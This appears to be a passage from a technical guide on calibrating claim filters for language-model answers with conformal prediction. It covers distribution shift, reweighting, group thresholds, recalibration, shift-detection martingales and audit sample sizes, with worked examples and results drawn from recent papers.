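When a rule is fitted to one dataset and applied to another, which dataset it is fitted to can matter more than how similar the two are. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tested a conformal rule that keeps the opening steps of a chain of reasoning, with a target of at most 5% of the kept openings containing an error. When the rule was fitted to arithmetic problems and applied to GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. With the datasets swapped, it was 5.1%. The distance between the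 datasets is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. Mistakes in word problems may be harder to detect, which would make a rule fitted to them strict enough for arithmetic. The experiment transferred both the error-predicting model and its threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the failure.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) compared language models' confidence with their accuracy when extracting medical terms from US drug labels and radiology reports. On most sections of the drug labels, GPT-4.1 was slightly underconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.4 to 5.5 points. On the radiology reports, models from the same family were overconfident by 10 to 53 points. The drug labels follow a standard format, while the reports use clinical shorthand and often imply a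 negation without stating it.

A threshold chosen on the drug labels would probably accept too many errors in the radiology reports. Even when calibrated on the reports themselves, neither of the two models tested could keep errors among accepted terms to 5%. At a limit of 10%, one had to reject 19.6% of its terms and the other 59.3%. The models were extracting terms rather than checking claims, but a verifier that reads the same shorthand could easily have similar trouble. One threshold may therefore not suit all of a hospital's documents, even though they are all medical.

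Based on these tests, coverage is likely to fall when the subject changes, but an operator can't use them to estimate how far it would fall for contracts or patient records. The results range from almost no loss to an error rate nearly three times the intended one.

### The same question with different scores

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with messages, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, the messages pushed 19.8% of the right answers out of the accepted set and brought 3.2% into it, for a net loss of 16.6 points.

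The effect on a grounding verifier may be smaller, since it can check claims against a source document. But some systems put an earlier verdict or another agent's comments into the verifier's prompt. If the calibration prompts didn't contain this material, the scores may shift even though the documents and claims are the same. Comparing the old and new documents would not reveal this shift.

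## Restoring the bound by reweighting, grouping or recalibrating

An operator can repair the filter in several ways when its inputs no longer match the calibration data. Reweighting requires unlabelled examples of the new inputs, grouping requires knowledge of which kinds of input the system handles, and adding a safety margin requires a limit on how large the shift can be. Recalibrating requires fresh labels, but it is the only repair that works without an assumption about how the old and new data are related.

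### Reweighting the calibration responses

Take the company assistant from the previous section, and suppose that contracts account for one-third of its calibration responses but two-thirds of its responses in use, with staff policies making up the rest. Reweighting corrects the imbalance by giving each calibration response a weight equal to the density ratio

r(x) = (probability of input x in use) / (probability of input x in calibration).

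The ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 for contracts and (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 for policies.

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas published this method in 2019, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* restates it. For a claim filter, let Rᵢ be the lowest safe threshold of calibration response i. The filter uses the smallest τ for which

(sum of r(xᵢ) over responses with Rᵢ ≤ τ) ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of all r(xᵢ) + r(x_new)).

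The new response's weight is added to the right side but not to the left, because its lowest safe threshold is unknown. If no τ is high enough, the filter deletes everything. When all weights are 1, the formula gives the same threshold as ordinary calibration.

Suppose three of the nine calibration responses in the earlier example are about contracts: E, G and H, with values of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.92. The nine weights add up to 9, and a new contract response brings the total to 11. A target of 80% requires a weight of 8.8. The six policy responses, E and G have a combined weight of only 7, so H must be included and the threshold rises to 0.92, compared with 0.74 without weights. A target of 90% requires a weight of 9.9, which exceeds the calibration total of 9, so the filter deletes the whole response.

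The weights fix the step of the proof that relied on exchangeability. Under covariate shift, the probability that each of the ten responses is the new one is proportional to its density ratio instead of being equal for all ten. If the ratios are correct, the bound of 1 − α holds again.

In practice the operator has to estimate the ratios, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones:

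r(x) = P(new | x)/P(old | x) × (number of old inputs)/(number of new inputs).

If the classifier was trained on 1,000 old and 500 new inputs and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the ratio for that input is (0.8/0.2) × (1,000/500) = 8. This calculation doesn't require labels for the new inputs.

### How much calibration data is left

Uneven weights make a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

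n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration responses have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 59 and their squares to 250.9, so n_eff is 59²/250.9, or about 14.

The loss affects the threshold. A new response with a weight of 5 brings the total weight to 64, of which the calibration responses make up 59. A 90% target requires calibration responses weighing at least 57.6 to fall at or below the threshold. Those above it can therefore weigh at most 1.4 together, so none of the ten heavy responses can be among them. One high-scoring unsupported claim in any of those ten can raise the threshold for all responses. A 95% target is impossible because it requires 60.8, although 19 equally weighted calibration responses would be enough to meet it.

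The same measure shows that reweighting can't make up for a shortage of labelled responses of the kind the system now produces. If 80 calibration responses are about policies and 20 about contracts, and the system moves to an even mix, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5 and n_eff is 64. If the system moves entirely to contracts, the policy responses get a weight of 0 and n_eff is 20, the number of contract responses that people have labelled.

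### Estimating the weights from a batch of prompts

Density ratios are hard to estimate for text because prompts from two fields are often so different that a classifier separates them almost perfectly. The ratio for a new prompt is then enormous, and the weighted filter deletes everything.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* proposes DS-CP, which makes two changes. It trains the classifier on embeddings of the calibration prompts and of an unlabelled batch of new prompts. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with a fixed value λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one threshold applies to the whole batch. In the example of 100 responses, λ would be 5.

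The researchers tested DS-CP on multiple-choice exam questions from 17 subjects, using 16 open models. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target of 90%. Standard conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs for every model, and its median coverage was below 90% for several models. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 and made severe shortfalls less common, while the sets of possible answers grew modestly. (The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.)

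The largest gains came on the pairs where the standard method did worst, and pairs that already met the target changed little. The researchers take this as evidence that DS-CP responds to the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set. That is plausible, but enlarging every set could produce the same pattern, because coverage that is already high has less room to rise. A more convincing test would compare DS-CP with the standard method after raising the latter's target until its sets were equally large. The study also doesn't compare DS-CP with the original weighted method.

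The accompanying theorem is weaker than the one for exact density ratios. If λ is at least as large as every calibration weight, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[Σ πᵢdᵢ],

where πᵢ is the share of the total weight that calibration example i receives, and dᵢ is the same kind of distance as in the bound by Barber and colleagues. The loss is small if the heavily weighted examples have scores distributed like those of the new inputs. But nobody can calculate it without labels from the new inputs, so the theorem explains when DS-CP should work without certifying that it does.

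An operator adapting DS-CP to a grounding filter would also have to embed more than the prompts. If the questions stay the same but the model that writes the answers changes, the classifier cannot distinguish old prompts from new ones, so the weights stay at about 1.

### Updating the weights as the inputs change

A batch of new inputs is not always available in advance, and the mix of inputs may keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies reweighting to a claim filter that handles a stream of responses. It re-estimates the density ratios as each unlabelled response arrives. It runs several estimators in parallel, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more responses, and combines them according to their recent performance. Estimators that restart often can follow sudden changes, while those that run longer give steadier estimates when little is changing. The weighted formula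 then sets a threshold for each response.

Hu and colleagues tested CoFact on answers to medical questions and on short biographies, with a target of 90%. They created shifts by resampling the test responses, gradually favouring longer answers in the medical set and people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages in the biographies. The table gives averages over 2,000 responses. "Claims kept" includes both correct and wrong claims, so it differs from retention.

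| Method | Medical: coverage | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: coverage | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard filter | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Filter with bounds for groups | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Weights estimated once from all test inputs | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

CoFact came close to the target on both datasets, including under three other patterns of change. On the medical questions, this meant removing an additional fifth or so of all claims compared with the standard filter. On the biographies, the standard filter was already within two points of the target, and estimating the weights once worked as well as updating them.

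CoFact's advantage on the medical questions may have little to do with tracking changes in the stream. When the shift was fixed throughout, CoFact still reached 90.4% and the one-off weights 85.9%, so the difference more likely comes from how the two methods estimate the ratios.

The simulated shifts also suit reweighting unusually well. Hu and colleagues drew the calibration and test responses from one pool and changed only how often each kind appeared, so the labels kept the same relation to the inputs and every kind of test response had counterparts in the calibration set. The size of the calibration set, about 2,400 medical responses, also helped. With about 240 responses, coverage was 92.0%, but the filter kept only 61.3% of claims.

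WildChat+ uses real user prompts, so it is a test closer to practice. Hu and colleagues labelled responses to 1,450 prompts, calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150, while the standard filter stayed below it throughout. Protection is therefore likely to be weaker for a period after a change, even if the method eventually adapts.

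The theorem behind CoFact bounds the gap between the average error rate over T responses and α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof gives a gap of at most

max{(V/T)^(1/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

where n is the number of calibration responses and V is the total change in the input distribution over the stream. (The theorem as printed has a faster rate, with V/T raised to the power 2/3, but the appendix proves only the slower one.) If the inputs keep changing at a constant pace, V grows in proportion to T, and the bound does not shrink however long the filter runs.

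The proof assumes covariate shift, a bounded density ratio, a true ratio that has the form of the logistic model used to estimate it, and estimated weights that do not collapse towards zero. Even then, the result applies only to average coverage over the whole stream, so coverage could be poor for a week while the average stays close to 90%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Setting a threshold for each group

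An operator who knows which group each response belongs to can calibrate a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier example of policy and contract questions, a single threshold gave 95% coverage for policies and 70% for contracts. Separate thresholds give each group at least 90% coverage on average over calibration sets, and the same guarantee holds for any mix of the two. The operator can also lower the threshold for policies, which keeps correct claims that the shared threshold deleted.

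Calibrating by group requires a separate calibration set for each group. With ten document types and 50 labelled responses for each, that is 500 responses. If the target is 95%, any group with fewer than 19 responses has no usable threshold.

Groups may also overlap, as when a response is both long and about a contract. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) developed a filter for this case. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the operator chooses a family of groups, and the method aims for

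P(the filter keeps an unsupported claim | the response belongs to G) ≤ α

for every group G in the family. Feng and colleagues, whose similarity-based filter appears in an earlier section, pursue conditional guarantees for answers written from retrieved documents. Making the groups ever smaller until each prompt has its own bound doesn't work, however. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that exact coverage for each input is generally impossible with finite data, unless the method makes strong assumptions or returns uselessly large sets. The equivalent for a filter is to delete nearly everything.

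Cherian and colleagues' method is the "filter with bounds for groups" in the table above. It was too strict on the medical claims, deleting most of them, and too lenient on the biographies, where its coverage was 16 points below that of the standard filter. Hu and colleagues conclude that group-wise bounds are not enough when the inputs keep changing. But a bound that held for groups defined by page views should have largely held after a shift towards less-viewed pages. The choice of groups or the setup of the method may therefore explain much of the failure, and the result is weak evidence against grouping in general.

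Grouping protects only against changes in the sizes of the groups. If a new writing model makes subtler errors in contract answers, the old contract responses no longer match the new ones, and the contract threshold fails just as a shared one would.

### When the mixture is unknown

Often the operator has labelled examples from each group but doesn't know the group of a new response. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate it. If λₖ is the estimated probability of group k, nₖ its number of calibration examples and mₖ(τ) the number of those with values at or below τ, the method picks the smallest τ for which

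Σ λₖmₖ(τ)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose the operator has 99 labelled responses about policies and 99 about contracts, and the classifier gives probabilities of 30% for policies and 70% for contracts. At a threshold of 0.80, 95 policy values and 70 contract values are low enough. Dividing each count by 100, one more than the number of responses in each group, gives a weighted sum of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70, or 77.5%. At a threshold of 0.90, the counts are 99 and 87 and the sum is 90.6%, which meets the target.

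If the method sets a threshold for each response, the bound requires the classifier's probabilities to be right on average among inputs that receive the same probabilities. If it instead averages the probabilities over a batch and sets one threshold, the bound requires only the estimated share of each group in the batch to be right, which is easier to achieve. In a test on photographs from 26 groups, with a target of 90% and 100 random mixtures, the batch version had an average coverage of 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard method averaged 90.5%, but its standard deviation was 2.6 points, so it fell further below the target on unfavourable mixtures.

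Wang and colleagues also have a version for data without group labels. It keeps only the calibration examples most similar to the new input and gives the closest ones more weight. They tested it by detecting Llama-3-8B's wrong answers to trivia questions and mathematics problems. The detector's threshold was meant to catch a chosen share of the wrong answers, whatever the mixture of the two subjects. Both the standard method and theirs caught roughly that share on average, but the share caught varied less across mixtures with theirs.

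This is the closest of their tests to a verifier's work, but it is an easy one, because trivia and mathematics look nothing alike and both were in the calibration set. The results also don't include how many correct answers the detector flagged. The theorems don't cover this version. Its behaviour depends on a setting that controls how sharply the weights favour similar examples, and an operator without labels from the new mixture has no reliable way to choose that setting.

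### Adding a safety margin

An operator who can't describe the new inputs may still be able to put an upper bound on how much they differ from the calibration data. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, so if that distance is at most ε, calibrating for 1 − α + ε keeps coverage at 1 − α or above. With a target of 90% and an ε of 5 percentage points, the operator calibrates for 95%.

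The margin substantially lowers retention. For the invented verifier with an AUROC of 0.95 in the section on calibration, raising the target from 90% to 95% cuts retention from 63% to 39%. For the one with an AUROC of 0.80, retention falls from 19% to 10%. If ε is 10 points, the filter has to delete everything.

A limit on the density ratio gives a different margin. If no combination of input and labels becomes more than B times as common, the error rate can't grow by more than a factor of B, so the operator calibrates for an error level of α/B. Moving from 20% contracts to 100% makes contracts five times as common, so the operator would need a calibration target of 98%. At that target, the better verifier would retain only about 17% of supported claims.

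If the possible groups are known, the operator can instead use the hardest group's threshold for every response. When Wang and colleagues compared this approach with their own on the photographs, the hardest-group threshold met the target for every mixture but overshot it by a wide margin.

All of these margins depend on a number or a list of groups that the operator has to supply. Unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but not how much the errors have changed. An ε taken from last year's changes is therefore a guess about this year's. If the guess is too small, the bound fails, and the operator can't detect the failure from unlabelled data.

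### Changed labelling standards and unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting and grouping both assume that old labels still apply to similar new inputs. If a company starts counting partly supported claims as unsupported, the labels change but the inputs don't, so a classifier can't tell old inputs from new ones. Every weight stays at 1 and the threshold doesn't move, although more of the claims above it now count as unsupported.

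Reweighting cannot make a calibration set resemble a kind of document it lacks, such as radiology reports. With correct density ratios, the original weighted method would delete the whole radiology report, which is safe but useless. CoFact could do the same if its estimator detected that the report was of a new kind.

DS-CP may give no such signal. Suppose its classifier finds every calibration prompt equally unlike the new ones and gives them all a weight of 0.001. The default λ is then also 0.001, and because the formula uses only each weight's share of the total, the threshold is the same as without reweighting. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because equal weights give the full n however small they are. With the default λ, the method therefore doesn't become more cautious when the weights are uniformly low, although *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction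 for Large Language Models* suggests that it does. The classifier in the method of Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the known groups. It would have to treat a radiology report as a mixture of policies and contracts.

| Repair | What the operator needs | If the labelling standard changes | If the inputs are of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
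| Reweighting | Unlabelled new inputs | Threshold stays wrong | Deletes everything or gives an unreliable threshold |
| Grouping | Labelled examples of each group | Thresholds stay wrong | No matching group |
| Safety margin | A limit on the shift | Works if the limit allows for it | Works if the limit allows for it |
| Recalibration | Labelled new responses | Works | Works |

### Why new labels are needed

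Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that this weakness extends beyond the methods above. They study classifiers that return a set of possible labels and must reach the target for each class separately. If the shift can take any form, labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs are not enough to find thresholds that are both valid and efficient.

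The proof constructs two situations that look identical without labels. In a claim filter, for example, the verifier might give a claim about liability a score of 0.93 in 20% of new contract responses. In one situation these claims are all supported, and a threshold of 0.74 meets the target. In the other they are all unsupported, and the threshold has to be at least 0.93. The documents, responses and scores are the same in both, so collecting another million unlabelled contracts wouldn't help to tell them apart. A filter that meets the target in both situations must delete most of the liability claims, even though this is unnecessary in the first.

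The result shows that labels are necessary only for a useful filter, since a filter that deletes everything is valid without them. The proof also allows any kind of shift, so a method that uses no new labels can still be valid if the operator has good reason to believe that only the inputs, or only the class frequencies, have changed. The disagreement between this result and the reweighting studies is therefore about how often such a belief is justified, which can't be determined from unlabelled data.

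In experiments on images and recorded human movements, Han and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each class on old data and measured coverage in the worst-covered tenth of the classes. The effect varied with the type of shift and could not be predicted from the old thresholds alone. Compared with a single threshold, separate thresholds raised coverage from 73.5% to 81.0% when the people in the recordings changed, but left it at practically zero when the recordings came from another dataset with a different sensor. When the images changed from sketches to photographs, separate thresholds lowered coverage from 86.9% to 78.0%, even though the sets of possible labels nearly tripled in size.

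### Labelling a small sample of new responses

The most direct repair is to draw responses at random from the new stream, label them, and calibrate again. The number of responses needed depends on the kind of bound. The ordinary conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets, and nine responses are enough for a 90% target. An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold reaches 90% coverage needs at least 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

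Han and colleagues use a binomial rule to choose the rank for this stronger bound. Applied to a filter, the rule selects the lowest rank k for which a binomial variable with n trials and a success probability of 0.9 has at most a 5% chance of being k or more. The table compares the two bounds for the invented verifier with an AUROC of 0.95, which retains 63% of supported claims when the calibration set is very large.

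| New labelled responses | Rank for 90% on average | Average retention | Rank for 95% confidence | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | 58% | 29 | 25% |
| 50 | 46 | 59% | 49 | 30% |
| 100 | 91 | 61% | 96 | 37% |
| 200 | 181 | 62% | 188 | 46% |

Extra labels save many claims from rejection under the stronger bound, because an operator with a small sample has to choose a very cautious threshold. They save few under the average bound, where they mostly make coverage more predictable.

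After reweighting, the calibration set of 100 responses has an effective sample size of 14, so it is about as informative as 14 new responses. Labelling 50 new responses gives a more stable threshold and doesn't depend on estimated density ratios or the old labelling standard. Reweighting is more attractive when the effective sample size stays in the hundreds or when labelling needs scarce specialists.

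A small new sample isn't always better than a large old one, though. In an experiment with 60 classes of movement, Han and colleagues found that thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7% coverage in the worst-covered tenth of classes, compared with 79.3% for thresholds from the old data. The new labels did better only when there were about 42 per class. The shift was moderate, and with a more severe one, fewer new labels would have been enough to outperform the old data.

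Bounding each class separately also requires more labels than bounding whole responses. Suppose an operator wants to catch at least 90% of unsupported claims and accept at least 90% of supported ones, with 95% confidence in both. Han and colleagues' rule requires at least 42 labelled claims of each kind for usable thresholds. If 5% of claims are unsupported, finding 42 of them takes about 840 labels on average.

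*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* uses recent labelled data to train a second model that predicts where the existing classifier is likely to fail. The method keeps the average bound and aims for more even coverage across inputs, without needing the classifier's original training data. In a grounding filter, the second model might learn that the verifier is unreliable on tables. Responses used to train the second model can't also be used to calibrate the threshold, so this method makes sense only with a fairly large labelled sample.

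If people already check every response, operators can adjust the filter's threshold after each one. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes the filter stricter after an error and slightly more lenient after a correct response. Hu and colleagues ran it on the medical questions with true labels after each response. With a very small step size, coverage was 88.2% and the filter kept 74.7% of claims, similar to CoFact's results without labels. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès recommend, coverage was 97.5% but the filter kept only 20.7% of claims. Operators would still need to tune the step size, and few have labels for every response.

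## Detecting shift in use and deciding when the bound no longer applies

Recalibration gives an operator a bound for the current inputs, but those inputs may change again the next month. Few operators can label every response, so most have to monitor metrics that don't require labels and use them to decide when to label a new sample.

### What to watch without labels

Document length shows whether documents are becoming too long for the verifier's context window. Embeddings of questions and documents reveal new topics. A change in the score distribution can come from the claims or from the verifier. The shares of claims removed and of empty responses show how much of each answer still reaches the reader.

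The operator can check whether a rented verifier has changed by having it rescore a fixed set of old claims every week. Because the claims and documents stay the same, any difference beyond normal random variation comes from the verifier. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed, human-labeled set to detect changes in a language model that grades other systems.

### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches could plausibly come from the same distribution. To run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version, the operator takes 500 responses from the calibration period and 500 recent ones, and notes only the highest claim score in each, because claims from one answer are not independent. The test statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any cutoff between the shares of the two batches that score at or below it. If nothing has changed, the gap exceeds

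1.36 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.086

in about 5% of comparisons. If 62% of the old responses and 74% of the new ones have a highest score of 0.95 or less, the gap is at least 12 points, which is good evidence of a change.

For embeddings, the operator can train the same kind of classifier used in reweighting on part of each batch and test it on the rest. A classifier guessing at random would get 113 or more of 200 held-out responses right less than 5% of the time.

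*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting shift on several datasets. Two-sample tests on a pretrained classifier's outputs worked best, which is a reason to start with the verifier's scores. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) includes an experiment on two samples of Amazon food reviews with different mixes of classes. Classifier-based tests detected many of the resulting changes, but they used about 30,000 examples, more than most operators would have.

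Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested detectors on simulated streams of text. Their decision models, built on Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, choose one of several listed options. When the stream moved to a new subject, a running total based on embedding distance raised an alarm in 97–98% of streams, after about 12 items on average. When only the frequencies of the correct options changed, detectors based on confidence or embeddings detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A chi-squared test on how often the model chose each option detected it in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, but also gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. The equivalent for a verifier is to monitor the share of claims it rejects.

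### Testing after every response

An operator who runs a two-sample test every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year. A conformal martingale avoids this problem because its false-alarm limit holds however often the operator looks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe the method, which works like a bet against exchangeability:

1. Measure how unusual each new response is, for instance by the distance from its document's embedding to the nearest one in a separate reference set.
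2. Calculate p, the share of responses so far with a smaller distance, breaking ties at random. If the responses are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 0.5 + p after each response. The average factor is 1 under exchangeability, so the bet has no expected profit.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so with c = 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%. If contracts start to arrive and the next three values of p are 0.92, 0.85 and 0.97, the capital grows to 1.42 × 1.35 × 1.47, or about 2.8. If it grew by a factor of 1.4 with each response, it would reach 100 after 14 responses.

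When nothing changes, this bet usually loses money. After 100 responses without a shift, the capital is typically about 0.01, and the bet has to recover that loss before a later shift triggers an alarm. Vovk and colleagues' remedy, CUSUM, divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c. A false alarm is then guaranteed to take at least c responses on average. For a system that handles 1,000 responses a day, c = 100 could mean several false alarms a day, so c should be far higher.

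New documents also stop looking unusual once enough of them have arrived. The capital then stops growing and may fall, as Vovk and colleagues observed in some of their tests. An operator who ignores the first alarm may therefore not get another.

In a test on wine data rather than text, the distance measure raised an alarm after a median of 29 wines following a switch from white to red. Measures based on prediction errors, which need labels, took between 55 and 720 wines.

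*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to text and images, including data from an AI system that writes clinical notes. The method learns what to bet on as the data arrive. For example, a language model can propose a concept that seems to have become more common, and the next bet compares the new item with a calibration set's average for that concept. On three datasets, this detected shifts faster than fixed measures did at the same false-alarm level. The theoretical limit on false alarms holds only as the calibration set becomes large, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

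### Missed failures and harmless alarms

Suppose a company filters 1,000 contract answers a month at a threshold of 0.74. In April its lawyers decide that a claim is unsupported if it leaves out an exception stated in the contract. The table shows how the same 10,000 claims would be labelled under each standard.

| Score | Claims | Unsupported, old standard | Unsupported, new standard |
|---|---|---|---|
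| Up to 0.74 (removed) | 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Above 0.74, up to 0.90 | 3,000 | 80 | 200 |
| Above 0.90 | 3,000 | 20 | 100 |

The filter lets through 100 unsupported claims under the old standard and 300 under the new one. If no answer contains more than one of them, coverage falls from 90% to 70%. But the documents, claims, score histogram and share of claims removed stay the same, so any test that uses only these has the same chance of raising an alarm as it would if the standard had not changed. A new writing model could cause a similar failure if its errors scored as high as the old model's correct claims, although its wording might make the change detectable.

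The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm over a harmless change. If the company adds a two-page cover sheet to every contract, document lengths and embeddings change, but coverage stays the same if the scores do. Even a rise in the share of claims removed can be harmless. If the writing model starts making more errors that score around 0.1, the filter removes them all and coverage doesn't change.

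The chi-squared alarms in the tests by Saeed and colleagues were partly of this kind. The fine-tuned smaller model was 89–90% accurate after the option frequencies changed, up from 79% on the original mix, partly because the new items were easier.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated two gradual distribution shifts, one harmless and one that made a classifier much less accurate. Conformal martingales behaved similarly in both cases, even though they used the true labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend testing directly whether the error rate has risen.

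### Auditing a labelled sample

To audit a filter, the operator draws responses at random from the current stream, and people check every claim the filter kept. A response fails if any of these claims is unsupported. As in recalibration, the smallest useful sample is 29 responses. If none of them fails, the audit supports 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is below 5%. This result doesn't depend on the new inputs being similar to the calibration data.

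Allowing for failures requires a larger sample:

| Failures allowed | Responses needed | Chance of passing if coverage is 95% | If coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

A failed audit is weak evidence that coverage is below 90%, because even a filter with 95% coverage fails the smallest audit about three times in four.

Empty responses always pass, so the operator should count them separately. If 15 of the 29 responses are empty, the other 14 support coverage of only about 81% among the answers that people read. The operator should draw enough responses to get at least 29 that are not empty, and report the share of empty ones next to the result.

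The operator must also choose the audit size in advance. If the operator starts with 29 responses, continues to 46 after one failure, and goes on to 61 after two, a filter with exactly 90% coverage would pass at some stage 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Betting can also correct for repeated checks here. The operator starts with a capital of 1, multiplies it by 1.08 after each response that passes and by 0.28 after each failure, and accepts the filter when the capital reaches 20. At 90% coverage, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 1, so a filter with coverage of 90% or less has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted. Acceptance takes at least 39 responses if none fail and 57 if one does, but the operator can check after every response.

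Separate monthly audits also need a correction if the operator wants 95% confidence that all the year's conclusions are right. Dividing the 5% error allowance by 12 raises the number of failure-free responses required in each audit from 29 to 53.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same theory to detect deterioration. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a chosen tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often it is checked. They tried the test on an image classifier that returned sets of labels with a coverage target of 90%, and tolerated a drop in coverage of five percentage points. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently reduced coverage by more than that. The method needs labels, but they can arrive late.

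If a language model labels the audits, a change in that model can look like a change in coverage. Rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled claims helps tell the two apart.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A system can also decline to answer, or send the response to a person, when an input is too far from the calibration data. This changes which responses the reader sees, so a bound calculated over all responses no longer applies to the ones shown.

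Suppose 100 of 1,000 filtered responses contain an unsupported claim, so coverage, the share of responses without one, is 90%. The system abstains on 300 of the 1,000. If only 10 of the faulty responses are among those 300, coverage among the other 700 falls to 87%. If 60 of the faulty responses are among them, coverage rises to 94%. In general, if overall coverage is 1 − α and the system answers a share a of inputs, coverage among its answers is at least 1 − α/a, or 86% in this example. To get a bound for the answers alone, the operator should fix the abstention rule first and then calibrate only on responses that pass it.

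Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs lowers the error rate only if those inputs are more likely to produce errors. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, embedding distance alone ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, close to chance. Scores that measure a model's uncertainty can do better. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapted two methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and obtained AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69 on common-sense questions, which is still far from reliable.

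SHIFT-JEV therefore uses distance only to choose a threshold. It answers an input only if a separate risk score, learned from signals such as the model's confidence, meets that threshold. The procedure tests thresholds from strict to permissive on held-out labelled data. It stops at the first one whose error rate among answered inputs might exceed the limit, and uses the last one that passed. Unfamiliar inputs, and all inputs after an alarm, get a threshold at least as strict as the usual one.

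The resulting guarantee is that the error rate among answered inputs stays below the limit with 90% confidence. It assumes that the new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data for their domain, and that the risk score and candidate thresholds come from separate data. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, and report how often the error rate exceeded 10% in 27 tests (nine shifted datasets with three training runs each):

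| Rule | Smaller model: inputs answered | Tests over 10% | Larger model: inputs answered | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |
| Highest probability, tested threshold | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned risk score, one tested threshold | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |

The conformal sets did badly partly because their bound covers all inputs, not just the ones the system answers. The learned score clearly helped the smaller model, but choosing thresholds by distance added almost nothing. With a limit of 5%, SHIFT-JEV answered almost none of the shifted inputs, so its lack of violations there is weak evidence that it stays within the limit.

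SHIFT-JEV also has the blind spot described above. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, every answer was wrong, but the system still answered about 60% of the time because its distance measure used only the input text, which had not changed. A grounding filter that measured the distance between documents would also miss a change in the claims written from them.

### Moving from encyclopaedia articles to contracts

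Suppose a company calibrated its filter on answers written from encyclopaedia articles, with a target of 90% and a threshold of 0.74. It now wants to use the same system for supplier contracts. (All the figures are invented.)

The company's plan to move the filter from encyclopaedia answers to contracts is enough reason to audit it, without a shift detector to confirm that contracts are different. Until the audit is complete, the company may say only that it calibrated the filter on encyclopaedia answers and hasn't measured its coverage on contracts. A person should check each contract answer before anyone relies on it.

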